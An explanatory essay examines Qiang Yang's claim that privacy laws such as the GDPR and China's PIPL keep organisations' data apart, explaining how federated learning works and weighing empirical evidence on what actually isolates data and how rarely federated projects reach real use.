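# Qiang Yang on data islands, privacy law and federated learning

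## Background: Qiang Yang, federated learning and the laws on sharing personal data

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data from several holders without any of them handing over their records. Google researchers introduced it in 2016 for mobile phones. The computer scientist Qiang Yang took it up for companies and hospitals that each hold part of the information a model needs. Since about 2018, Yang has presented it as a lawful way to connect "data islands" (数据孤岛), which are bodies of data that their holders cannot or will not combine with others. Others dispute both that privacy law is what keeps the islands apart and that federated learning protects privacy well enough to satisfy the law.

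Yang taught at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) from 2001 to 2023 and joined Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) on 1 April 2025, according to PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang*. Another staff profile, PolyU's *Professor YANG Qiang*, lists him as founding director of Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, co-founder of the AI company 4th Paradigm and, from 2018 to 2025, chief AI officer of WeBank, a Chinese digital bank. On 1 April 2026 he became director of PolyU's new Research Institute for Federated Learning, which is also meant to "drive industrial AI applications", according to PolyU's *Establishment of Research Institute for Federated Learning (RIFL)* (2026). WeBank built and promoted the technology that Yang recommends. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) set out the method for use between organisations, and two of Yang's three co-authors on the paper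 worked at the bank. Yang therefore has a professional stake in the remedy he proposes, though that is no argument against the remedy or his diagnosis.

### Why training usually gathers data in one place

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running the model on examples, measuring its error, calculating how each parameter should change to reduce that error, and adjusting it slightly. The gradient lists the direction and size of those changes. A training run repeats this cycle thousands of times or more, usually with a new small sample from the whole dataset each time.

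That routine is faster when all the examples are on one set of machines, because splitting them among ten organisations means sending a message to all ten at every step. Developers can also clean the pooled records, match them to each other and spot faults. Pooling adds more cases and more facts about each case, both of which tend to improve predictions. Yang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a chain in which one party collects and transfers the data, a second cleans and merges it, and a third uses the merged data to build models for others to use.

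### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The text and photographs on people's phones are useful for training language and image models, but they are often too private, too large or both to send to a data centre. The paper proposed keeping the data on the phones and sending the model to them instead.

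1. A coordinating server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each returns a model update: its changed parameters, or the gradient that would change them.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model.
5. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins. Training stops when the error no longer falls.

The server usually combines the copies by averaging their parameters, giving more weight to participants with more data. Suppose one hospital trains on 3,000 patients and another on 1,000, and a parameter ends up at 0.8 in the first copy and 0.4 in the second. The new shared value is (3,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.4) ÷ 4,000, or 0.7. The server can calculate this from the two parameter values and the two patient counts, without needing any patient records.

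Messages are slow and use up resources, so it is important to keep the number of rounds low. McMahan and colleagues had each device do more work on its own before reporting back. In tests on five model designs and four datasets, this cut the number of rounds to between a tenth and a hundredth of what the standard step-by-step method needed. Their method also worked when the amount and kind of data differed from one device to the next, as they do on phones.

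In 2017 Google proposed a version of federated learning for Android phones, in which each phone updates the model locally and uploads the new parameters to Google's cloud. Yang and colleagues credit Google with the concept and extend it to organisations. Their version adds protection at the third step of the round, where participants disguise their updates before sending them. They can do this by encrypting the updates, adding random noise, or splitting each number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The server computes the total without seeing any individual update. The design assumes honest participants and an "honest-but-curious" server, meaning one that follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives.

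They also propose judging a federated model by how close its accuracy comes to that of a model trained on all the data in one place. If the two accuracies differ by less than some small number δ, the federated system has "δ-accuracy loss".

### The horizontal, vertical and transfer forms

Each organisation's data can be pictured as a table with one row per person and one column per fact. Yang and colleagues sort federated learning into three forms according to whether the rows or columns of different organisations' tables match.

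In horizontal federated learning, the parties' tables have the same columns but different rows. Two regional banks, for example, record much the same things about their customers but have few customers in common. Combining their tables would add rows, and the five-step round above works unchanged. Google's phones are also a horizontal case.

In vertical federated learning, the datasets have matching rows but different columns, as with a bank and an online retailer that serve the same city. The simple round doesn't work here because neither company can calculate the model's error alone. Suppose the companies are A and B, and only B knows the outcome the model has to predict, such as whether a customer bought a product. In the simplest kind of model, the prediction for a customer is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from A's columns and *b* from B's. If the true outcome is *y*, the error is *a* +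 *b* − *y*. A needs that error to adjust its parameters but must not see *b* or *y*.

In the solution that Yang and colleagues describe, the companies first use an encrypted matching procedure to find the customers they share without revealing the rest. A third party, C, then gives A and B a key that can encrypt numbers but not decrypt them. A encrypts *a* and sends it to B. B adds its own encrypted figures and returns the error, still encrypted. The scheme uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, so A can combine the encrypted error with its own customer data to get an encrypted gradient. A masks the gradient by adding a random number and sends the result to C, which decrypts it and sends it back. A then subtracts the random number. B does the same for its own columns.

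Both companies have to trust C not to side with the other, and Yang and colleagues suggest using a government authority or secure hardware for this role. After training, each company holds only the parameters for its own columns, so the two must cooperate again whenever either wants a prediction. In horizontal federated learning, by contrast, each partner can use the finished model on its own.

Federated transfer learning is for cases where neither rows nor columns match well. The example is a bank in China and an e-commerce company in the United States that have few customers in common and record few of the same details about them. The partners use their shared customers to learn a common way of representing both kinds of data, then apply it to customers that only one of them has.

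### What the GDPR requires of organisations that share data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A factory's sensor readings or a company's own accounts fall outside it unless they relate to such a person. The regulation defines "processing" broadly, to include storing, using, disclosing and combining data, so an organisation needs a legal ground both for sending customer records to a partner and for training a model on those records itself.

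Article 6 lists six such grounds, and one is enough:

- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the person;
- it is necessary to meet a legal obligation;
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests;
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the organisation or of a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them.

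The last ground matters most for two companies that want to pool records without asking every customer for consent. It requires weighing the interests involved, and public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. Article 9 also prohibits processing health data, genetic data and some other sensitive kinds of data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent, so hospitals face stricter rules than banks.

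Even with a legal ground, an organisation must follow Article 5's limits on what it may do with data it already holds. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for specified purposes and may not then process the data in a way incompatible with them. A bank that collected repayment histories to run its loans would have to consider whether training a shared model is compatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists factors to consider, including the link between the old and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences for customers, and safeguards such as encryption. Subject to safeguards, the GDPR does not regard scientific research and statistics as incompatible with the original purpose. Data minimisation, also in Article 5, restricts the data to what is necessary for the purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the habit of collecting every column in case it improves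 the model.

None of these rules apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, in the preamble to the European Union's regulation, data is anonymous if neither the organisation nor anyone else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and the technology available. Data in which codes have replaced names is still personal if someone could use additional information to reverse the step. The regulation calls this pseudonymisation.

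For breaches of these basic principles, Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR sets conditions for one organisation to give personal data to another, but these provisions contain no general ban on doing so. Article 1(3) even rules out data protection as a ground for restricting the free movement of personal data within the Union. Some of the conditions require judgement, and an organisation that judges wrongly can face a large penalty.

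The European Commission has proposed loosening some of the conditions. Its plan would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the information, and would have explicitly included legitimate interests as a ground for AI processing. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* reported in June 2026 that the proposal was still before the Council of the EU and that the latest compromise text had deleted both changes.

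### What Chinese law requires

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017, so it was in force when Yang began to make the argument. Article 42 forbids network operators to provide personal information to others without the consent of the person concerned, according to DigiChina's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, published by Stanford University. The one exception is information processed so that nobody can identify a specific individual or recover the identity. "Network operator" includes the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, which covers most companies of any size. The fine was one to ten times the unlawful gains, or up to RMB 1 million if there were none.

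That rule still applies. It appears in nearly the same words as Article 44 in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version in force since 1 January 2026. The amended law leaves the penalties to other statutes and directs network operators to the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which now contains most of the detail.

The PIPL has been in force since 1 November 2021. Its term "personal information processor" means the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which the GDPR calls the controller. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) gives seven legal bases for processing. The first is consent, and the others cover contracts and staff management, statutory duties, emergencies, news reporting in the public interest, information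 that is already lawfully public, and anything else that laws or administrative regulations provide for. Unlike the GDPR, the PIPL does not include legitimate interests, which is probably the most important difference between the two regimes for data pooling.

Under Article 23, an organisation that provides personal information to another must tell the individuals who the recipient is, what it will do with the information and which categories it will receive, and must obtain their "separate consent". A general agreement to terms of service is not enough. The recipient must keep to what the individuals were told, and needs fresh consent to change the purpose. Under Article 13, consent is not required where one of the other six bases applies, but two banks that wanted to pool loan records to improve a credit model would struggle to find one that fits, so in practice they would have to ask their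 customers for consent.

Other routes have lighter formalities. Under Article 21, an organisation may entrust processing to a contractor if a contract fixes the purpose, period and method and the organisation supervises the work. The contractor may not use the information for its own purposes. Under Article 20, organisations that jointly decide the purposes and means of processing must agree on their respective duties, and if one causes damage through an infringement, the others are liable too. Articles 55 and 56, in the National People's Congress translation, require an organisation to assess the impact before it entrusts processing to a contractor or provides information to another party, and to keep the report for three years.

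Like the GDPR, the PIPL does not apply to anonymous data, but its definition is more absolute. The gazette text, the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), excludes anonymised (匿名化) information from personal information. Article 73 defines anonymisation as processing that makes it impossible to identify specific people or restore the information. Under the GDPR, whether data is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, but Article 73 includes no such test. Read literally, the article sets a standard that few useful datasets about individuals could meet. Data that can be tied to a person only with additional information counts as "de-identified", and the law still applies to it.

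Under Article 66, an organisation that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases the fine can reach RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the authorities can also suspend the business, fine the responsible managers up to RMB 1 million each and temporarily bar them from senior posts.

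## Yang's argument, from 2018 to 2026

Yang first made the argument in Chinese, in a 2018 article with three colleagues called 《联邦学习》 ("Federated Learning"). That was also the year in which Yang's team extended Google's idea from phones to organisations, according to Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *2021 Global Report of Federated Learning Research and Application Trend*. Two English versions followed in early 2019. One was the paper in which Yang and colleagues defined the horizontal, vertical and transfer forms. The other was a talk at AAAI, a large AI conference, where Yang, in *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*, made the same case with more examples. Between them they give five premises:

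1. **Most fields have little data.** AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned from 300,000 games. Few industries have anything comparable. A law firm that reviews contracts typically has 10,000 to 20,000 labelled examples, and a lender may have only about 100 large loans to learn from.
2. **The data is scattered.** An online seller knows its products and what each customer bought, but not what the customer can afford or how they usually pay. Someone else has that information.
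3. **Competition, privacy and security concerns, and complicated administration keep it scattered.** Even departments of the same company resist combining their data.
4. **New laws bar the usual remedy**, which is to pass data from the company that collected it to others. Users may not know what later models will do with their data, so these transactions "violate laws such as the GDPR".
5. **AI may therefore face another downturn unless models can learn from data that stays where it is.**

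The fifth premise has to be inferred. Yang and colleagues open by asking whether AI will go through another slump and what might cause it. They never answer directly, but they later describe isolated data and the emphasis on privacy as the next challenges for the field.

In the talk, Yang recommended transfer learning for scarce data and federated learning for scattered data. Transfer learning adapts a model trained on plentiful data to a task with few examples. He said data is often both scarce and scattered, so he also wanted a method that combined the two techniques.

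The fourth premise is the most strongly worded but has the least support. Users' uncertainty about future models could make a particular transfer unlawful, but Yang and colleagues do not examine the GDPR's legal grounds to show that it usually does. By their own account, China's Cybersecurity Law also lets companies trade data with third parties, provided they make sure that the contract follows data protection obligations. The law's consent rule, which they leave out, would have supported the premise better. Yang worded it even more strongly in the talk, saying that parties "cannot exchange raw data by law".

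Yang welcomes these laws and does not want them weakened. In the paper, he and his colleagues write that the laws "will clearly help build a more civil society", and in the talk he uses Facebook's data scandal, which affected more than 50 million people, to show why the public wants more control. He and his colleagues hope to turn AI researchers' attention from improving models' performance to finding lawful ways of combining data.

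### The bank and the retailer

Yang illustrated vertical federated learning with two small tables. A retailer has three columns of data on customers U1 to U7. A bank has two columns on U1 to U4 and U8 to U10, plus the yes-or-no outcome that the model has to predict. Only U1 to U4 appear in both tables, and pooling would produce this:

| Customer | Retailer's data | Bank's data | Outcome (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
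| U1 | 9, 80, 600 | 6000, 600 | No |
| U2 | 4, 50, 550 | 5500, 500 | Yes |
| U3 | 2, 35, 520 | 7200, 500 | Yes |
| U4 | 10, 100, 600 | 6000, 600 | No |

The companies want to train the model without creating this table. Take U2, and suppose that partway through training the retailer's parameters give a partial score of 0.3 and the bank's give 0.5 (both figures are invented for illustration). The prediction is 0.8. "Yes" counts as 1, so the error is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The retailer's gradient is the error multiplied by its own data on U2:

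−0.2 × (4, 50, 550) = (−0.8, −10, −110)

The minus signs mean the retailer should raise its three parameters, since the prediction was too low. The gradient of a squared error is actually twice this, but Yang and colleagues drop the 2, which affects only the size of the step.

The retailer must get this gradient without learning the bank's score or the outcome. In the protocol that Yang and colleagues give, a third party, C, has issued both companies with a key that only encrypts, and the calculation then goes like this:

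1. The retailer encrypts 0.3 and sends it to the bank.
2. The bank works out 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, encrypts it and adds it to the retailer's encrypted number. The result is −0.2 in encrypted form, which the bank cannot read. It sends this to the retailer.
3. The retailer, which cannot read it either, multiplies it by 4, 50 and 550. The encryption scheme permits this because the multipliers are ordinary numbers. The retailer now has its gradient in encrypted form and adds a random mask to each part, say 7, 31 and 12.
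4. C decrypts the masked figures, sees 6.2, 21 and −98, and sends them back. The retailer subtracts the masks.

The bank gets its own gradient in the same way: −0.2 × (5500, 500) = (−1100, −100). It also sends C the encrypted squared error, so that everyone can follow whether training is working. The bank can assemble this error from encrypted pieces: 0.3² + (−0.5)² + 2 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.04. Yang and colleagues write that the protocol "does not reveal any information to C", but their table of steps shows that C reads this total without a mask.

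The scheme would fail if U2 were the only customer, because the retailer could divide −0.8 by 4 to recover the error, then subtract its own 0.3 to get the bank's −0.5. In practice, each company adds up its gradient over all the shared customers before C decrypts anything. The retailer then receives three sums, one for each column, which depend on four unknown errors, and three equations are not enough to find four unknowns. Yang and colleagues base their security argument on having fewer equations than unknowns. They assume that there are far more customers than columns and that both companies follow the procedure honestly.

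After training, the retailer has three parameters and the bank has two. Each also knows which customers they share, so the retailer has learned that U1 to U4 have accounts at the bank. Later predictions reveal a little more. In a second version of *GDPR, Data Shortage and AI*, Yang has the bank send an encrypted customer ID to the retailer, which returns its partial score. The bank adds this to its own score, so it sees the 0.3, a single number that summarizes what the retailer knows about U2.

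### How much accuracy the method may lose

Yang and colleagues define a federated model as having δ-accuracy loss if its accuracy is within δ of the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data. Suppose the pooled model is right in 85% of cases and the federated model in 83%. The difference is 0.02, so the federated model meets the definition for δ = 0.03 but not for δ = 0.01. The definition does not set a value for δ, so users have to decide how much loss of accuracy to accept.

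In the bank-and-retailer example the loss should be zero, because each company receives exactly the gradient it would have calculated from the pooled table. Yang and colleagues call such a model "lossless", but the comparison is only with pooled data on the four shared customers, and the bank has outcomes for seven. Federated training adds three columns to the bank's data but leaves out three of its customers. Whether the result beats a model trained on the bank's own data depends on how informative the new columns are.

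Other models are harder to encrypt. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, measures its error with a logarithm, which this kind of encryption cannot calculate. In the talk, Yang replaced it with a polynomial:

log(1 + e^−z) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8

Here *z* is large and positive when the model is confidently right. At *z* = 1 the true value is 0.313 and the approximation gives 0.318. At *z* = 4 the true value is 0.018 but the approximation gives 0.693, the same as for a model that is guessing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations trade some accuracy for privacy.

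### Why competitors would join

Encryption does not address competition, one of the causes in Yang's third premise. A company that could lawfully join might still stay out to keep its advantage. Yang's answer is to share the proceeds. In an interview with the financial technology site DigFin, *What is Federated AI?*, he said that in the digital economy "data is like money" and that sharing it is "like a joint investment". He thought user data began to add value with just 2,000 sources, and that a handful of seemingly unrelated companies could also be enough.

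In the vertical form of federated learning, the companies keep their records to themselves, but the finished model makes predictions about individuals. In the bank-and-retailer example, it is meant to score someone like U2. DigFin wrote that the method could not show whether a particular person was a good risk for life insurance, which is wrong for the vertical form.

In the AAAI talk, Yang had already proposed a formula for dividing the income. At each payment, a participant's claim is

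*u* = ω*q* + *Y* + *c* + *Q*

where *q* is how much its data improved the model, *Y* is what the federation still owes it, *c* is the new cost of contributing and *Q* reflects how long it has been waiting for payment. The weight ω sets how much contribution counts. The federation then divides its budget in proportion to the claims.

Yang's example has three data owners and ω = 10. Their contributions are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.75, the amounts owed are 10, 5 and 0, and the waiting terms are 7, 7 and 8. With no new costs, the claims come to 25, 21 and 15.5, so the first owner gets about 41% of the budget even though the second contributed more. Once the federation has paid its debts, the claims depend only on contribution. They fall to 8, 9 and 7.5, and the second owner gets the largest share, about 37%. The scheme would reward companies for joining early and waiting. But it needs a reliable measure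 of *q*. A dominant company may also still value its lead over rivals more than its share of the income.

### From "immoral" to "illegal"

Yang's premises changed little over the next two years, but the legal one became stronger. In the 2019 talk, Yang described data sharing between organisations as "Difficult, Impossible or Immoral". By 2021, the heading in Yang's slides in *An Introduction to Federated Learning* had become "Difficult, Impossible, Illegal". The four reasons listed under it, two of which are not about law, were the same as before: clinical trial data that cannot be shared, public demand for regulation such as the GDPR, corporate confidentiality and privacy concerns.

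*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, which Yang co-wrote for Communications of the ACM in 2020, is similarly categorical, describing the old way of collecting and sharing data as "no longer allowed". It is more cautious about federated learning, warning that connections between participants may be slow and unstable, and that large differences in the kinds and amounts of data they hold can bias the model or make training fail. Yang and his co-authors also considered the problem of incentives unsolved.

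In July 2020, *Three New Laws of AI* (Yang, 2020) gave privacy a larger role. In place of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, Yang proposes that AI should protect users' privacy, be secure against attack, and be able to explain itself to people. Federated learning comes under the first law, where Yang calls privacy "a fundamental interest of human beings". On this view, protecting privacy would be right even if no statute required it.

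In the talk, Yang also argued that the rules were tightening, citing a timeline of Chinese measures from 2009 to 2019 and the French regulator's fine against Google, then the largest under the GDPR. The French case concerned unclear information and invalid consent at a single company, so it shows that regulators enforce the GDPR but is little help in judging whether two banks may pool their records. Under the second law, Yang acknowledged that attackers had reconstructed training images from gradients, and said that WeBank researchers had found a complete defence.

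In these papers and talks, Yang relies on the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and China's Cybersecurity Law, civil law and data rules of the 2010s. He does not rely on the PIPL, which now governs most data sharing between Chinese companies.

### FATE and the IEEE standard

Yang's team at WeBank turned the proposal into open-source software called FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler). The first version, released in February 2019, included horizontal and vertical logistic regression and a method based on decision trees. WeBank contributed the project to the Linux Foundation that June and added vertical deep learning in November, according to Yang.

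Encryption made training slow. FATE's developers and their collaborators responded with BatchCrypt, which rounds gradient values and packs many of them into one long number before encrypting it. Yang reported that this made training 23 to 93 times faster and cut network traffic by a factor of 66 to 101, with less than 1% loss of accuracy.

Yang reports encouraging results from applications, though WeBank took part in the projects. In a test with six street cameras and 1,922 images, the federated model improved on the local one by 15%. In a project to predict strokes, Yang reported gains of 10% and more than 20% for two small hospitals, on a measure of how well a model ranks future stroke patients above other people. If the first premise is right, small hospitals should gain the most.

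FATE did not settle how different companies' systems should work together. DigFin compared what was missing to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions in a common format. WeBank led work on a standard at the IEEE, an engineering association, and the working group first met in Shenzhen in February 2019. The group had more than 20 members and met six times before the standard, IEEE 3652.1, came out in March 2021. Yang calls it the first international standard for federated learning. It is a guide that defines the method and its types, describes ten kinds of application, and covers performance evaluation and regulatory requirements. Companies can use it to agree on terms, but regulators do not have to accept that a project is lawful because it follows the guide.

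By 2021, Yang counted more than 530 organisations in the FATE community, including 370 companies and institutions and 164 universities, but he put the number of customers with live systems only in the dozens. Zhang and colleagues found that the 2019 paper had 986 citations by the end of May 2021, the third most of any paper on federated learning. The 2019 paper later won a Frontiers of Science Award, according to PolyU's *Prof. YANG Qiang co-authored the paper “Federated Machine Learning* (2025).

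### Language models

Large language models complicate the first premise. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, much of it public, so a company with few examples of its own no longer has to start from nothing. Yang partly anticipated this in the 2019 talk, where he pointed to BERT, an early language model from Google, and to image models trained on billions of Instagram pictures as sources to draw on for smaller tasks. At the time, he proposed pretrained models for scarce data and federated learning for scattered data.

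His later talks connect federated learning with large language models. The abstract of an HKUST lecture, *Trustworthy Federated Learning and Federated Large Language Models*, describes the task as making federated learning more trustworthy, effective and efficient, and connecting it seamlessly with large models. In July 2025 Yang spoke on "Federated Learning meets Large Language Models" at a workshop affiliated with ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to PolyU's *Prof. Yang Qiang gave an in-depth presentation on federated learning* (2025), he discussed combining pretrained language models with models for particular fields, and using language models to build agents that run on local devices.

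Here the large model provides general ability, and the data islands provide specialised knowledge missing from public text. This keeps the second premise but gives federated learning a narrower task than training a whole model from scattered records. The emphasis has also moved from the legal obstacle to how well the method works. Finance remains a main area of application, as it was in 2019.

Yang's June 2026 interview with the Taiwanese magazine Global Views Monthly (遠見) moved further from the original theme. The summary in PolyU's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views Monthly Interview* (2026) covers the hurdles to putting AI into practice and the education of students. Yang advises students to combine core academic knowledge with skills from other disciplines. The summary does not mention data islands or privacy law, but it is too short to show whether Yang has changed his mind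 about either.

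## Is privacy law what keeps data apart?

Yang lists competition and complicated administration, as well as privacy law, among the causes of data islands. His argument depends most on the legal cause, because he presents federated learning as the lawful alternative to a kind of sharing that the law forbids. If companies and hospitals would keep their data apart even without privacy law, a lawful way to connect it may not change much.

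Some lawyers also thought that the GDPR conflicted with large-scale machine learning. When the regulation began to apply, Lilian Edwards, then a law professor at the University of Strathclyde, said that big data was "completely opposed to the basis of data protection" (Meyer, 2018, *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem*). One reason is purpose limitation. People who build models often find a use for data only after collecting it, and nobody can validly consent to a purpose that is still unknown. Edwards also doubted that anonymising the data would help, since anyone who combines enough datasets can re-identify almost everybody. So the more datasets companies pool, the harder it is to keep the result outside the scope of the law.

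However, most of these objections apply equally to a bank that trains a model only on its own records. They are good reasons to think that the GDPR restrains machine learning, but weaker reasons to think that it is what keeps organisations' data apart.

### What companies did after the GDPR

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used monthly records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers to compare 16,281 firms that used only European data centres with 16,409 similar firms that used only American ones. Storage in the two groups had followed the same trend before the GDPR. In the first year after it took effect, the European firms' storage fell by about 13% relative to the American firms', and in the second year the gap reached 26%. Computation fell by 15%. These are relative declines, so the European firms' storage may still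 have been growing, but more slowly.

The GDPR probably caused the fall in storage. The results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers, so it is unlikely that firms just moved their data to other machines. Storage fell by about 6 percentage points more in countries whose regulators had a reputation for being stricter, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

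The study measures how much data firms store, though, not how isolated they are. Demirer and colleagues could see how many gigabytes a firm stored but not what the data was or where it came from. A retailer that deleted old customer records and a bank that stopped buying data from a partner would look the same in the study, even though only the bank would have become more isolated.

Demirer and colleagues' cost estimates are more useful for judging Yang's claim. The firms behaved as if the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 22% on average, with smaller increases for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. They also point out that the GDPR mostly made data more expensive to hold and did not introduce entirely new bans on using it. A 22% increase could well end some data sharing that was barely worthwhile before,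 but it is far from the outright ban that Yang described.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entries fell by 47%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, almost two months before the GDPR applied, while the number in Apple's store stayed level between the first and second quarters of 2018. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and decided that the dates did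 not fit, but they seem to have missed this clean-up. The GDPR probably did drive some apps out, since one in seven of the 650 German developers they surveyed reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs. But the share of apps it drove out is likely to be well below a third.

Even a correct count of lost apps would be weak evidence about data islands. The survey has a more relevant result, that almost all the developers who sold data to third parties reported lower revenue after the GDPR. This suggests the law hurt the trade in user data, at least in the app business. But Janßen and colleagues also cite two studies which found that websites' links to outside technology companies fell in number after the GDPR and then recovered.

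### Medical studies that stopped at the border

The clearest cases of law keeping data apart come from medical research between Europe and the United States, where the GDPR adds conditions on sending personal data out of Europe. Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* covered a study in which three networks of European academies estimated that GDPR requirements had affected more than 5,000 international health projects in 2019 alone. The rules had also delayed or ended at least 40 cancer studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

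NSHG-PM, a Nordic society for human genetics and precision medicine, says that the NIH and European countries had about 5,000 joint projects, and that at least 40 cancer studies were suspended or delayed. If these are the same 5,000 projects described as "affected", the word may mean only that the rules applied to them. Forty is under 1% of 5,000, though it is a minimum and counts only cancer research.

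In Times Higher Education's *US researchers see EU privacy rules as brake on collaboration*, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, explained the delays. He said the GDPR might not overtly forbid the existing arrangements for sharing trial data, but its wording was "sufficiently vague" that lawyers often could not agree, and the penalties were heavy. In *Federated Networks for Distributed Analysis of Health Data*, Hallock, Marshall and colleagues (2021) similarly blame complexity and misinterpretation for leaving health data "more siloed" under laws that were supposed to improve access.

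The best version of the legal diagnosis is probably that organisations keep data to themselves because they are unsure what the law allows. But this uncertainty supports Yang's remedy, federated learning, less than a plain ban on sharing data would. Lawyers who cannot agree on whether a hospital is allowed to send records abroad may also disagree about model updates.

### Secrecy, rivalry and incompatible software

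The data in WeBank's early pilot stayed apart for reasons other than privacy law. The bank wanted to judge the credit risk of small businesses, and a national centre for electronic invoices had records that would help. In DigFin's *Tencent’s WeBank applying “federated learning” in A.I*, Chen Tianjian, deputy general manager of WeBank's AI department, called the invoice information "secret" and said invoice centres were willing to take part because they would remain "the only owner and controller of their data".

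The invoices stayed on the centre's servers in encrypted form, and the two sides agreed to use the model only to assess the credit risk of small and micro-enterprises. Chen said the model had halved the number of defaults on WeBank's loans to these customers, but DigFin does not report what the bank compared that number with.

An invoice between two companies contains mostly business information, which privacy law doesn't cover unless, for example, one of them is a sole trader. Other rules may have applied to the centre, but the reasons Chen gave were secrecy and control. The pilot is therefore encouraging for federated learning, but it is also some evidence against the claim that privacy law is its main obstacle.

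The same is true of departments within one bank that do not share data with each other, a problem that both Yang and DigFin mention. China's separate-consent rule for providing data to another organisation does not apply to sharing between them. Legal limits on what the data may be used for still apply and may explain some of the reluctance, but managers who guard their own systems and budgets would be reluctant to share even without those limits.

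Software has also created new barriers. In China, federated learning belongs to a wider group of techniques called privacy computing (隐私计算), which let organisations calculate with each other's data without seeing it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The interconnection path and challenges of privacy computing platforms*, report that these systems have partly connected the data islands but have become "platform islands" (平台孤岛). Two organisations can usually work together only if they run the same platform, and banks, telecoms companies and internet companies have each built their own.

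If a bank uses FATE, WeBank's software, and a telecoms company uses a platform from another supplier, they could install both systems, or someone could write an adapter. A simple adapter passes instructions and results between the platforms without exposing the internal workings of either. Training a model together step by step also requires a shared method for encrypting and exchanging intermediate values such as gradients, which means changing the platforms' algorithms. Differences in how the platforms prepare data make connecting them harder still.

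Commercial interests make agreement harder. According to Liu and colleagues, large internet companies want their own protocols to become the standard, some companies prefer closed groups, and others are reluctant to reveal algorithms they regard as intellectual property. Most of the authors work for China Unicom, whose group has its own platform, so they are not neutral. Still, four years after the IEEE published its federated learning guide, the developers who set out to connect isolated data had not connected their own products, and privacy law can't be the main reason for that.

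### How many federated projects reached real use

Teo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 612 healthcare studies of federated learning published up to August 2023 and found that only 5.2%, or about 32, involved real-life application. If law were the main barrier to combining data and federated learning a lawful way past it, hospitals should have adopted it widely, because they have plenty of sensitive data and much to gain from combining it.

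Newer counts of real deployments are no higher for healthcare as a whole. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) found 25 among 772 studies, or 3.2%. This does not show that use has declined, since the review covered only PubMed and may have applied a stricter test. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, and most of the brain-tumour studies it lists used public collections of scans, which were never isolated.

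*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) reports that 9 of 22 studies used real data from several sites. This figure is not comparable with a count of deployments, because a study can use real data from several hospitals without any doctor using the model.

Most of the other papers report simulations. A researcher typically takes a dataset that is already in one place, divides it into parts, and trains as if each part belonged to a different hospital. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but no hospital has to open its firewall or sign an agreement, and the experiment connects no data that was previously isolated. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a scale from 0 to 5 to distinguish simulations from real federation. Real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their data and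 train across their actual boundaries. They think projects stay below that level largely because they lack governance and networks, rather than better algorithms.

Poor accuracy does not seem to be the explanation. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 articles on federated learning and related methods in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*. Models trained on pooled data were more accurate in 78% of comparisons, but they were better at ranking patients by risk in only 51%. When both kinds of model met the review's threshold for clinical use, they typically differed by around one percentage point.

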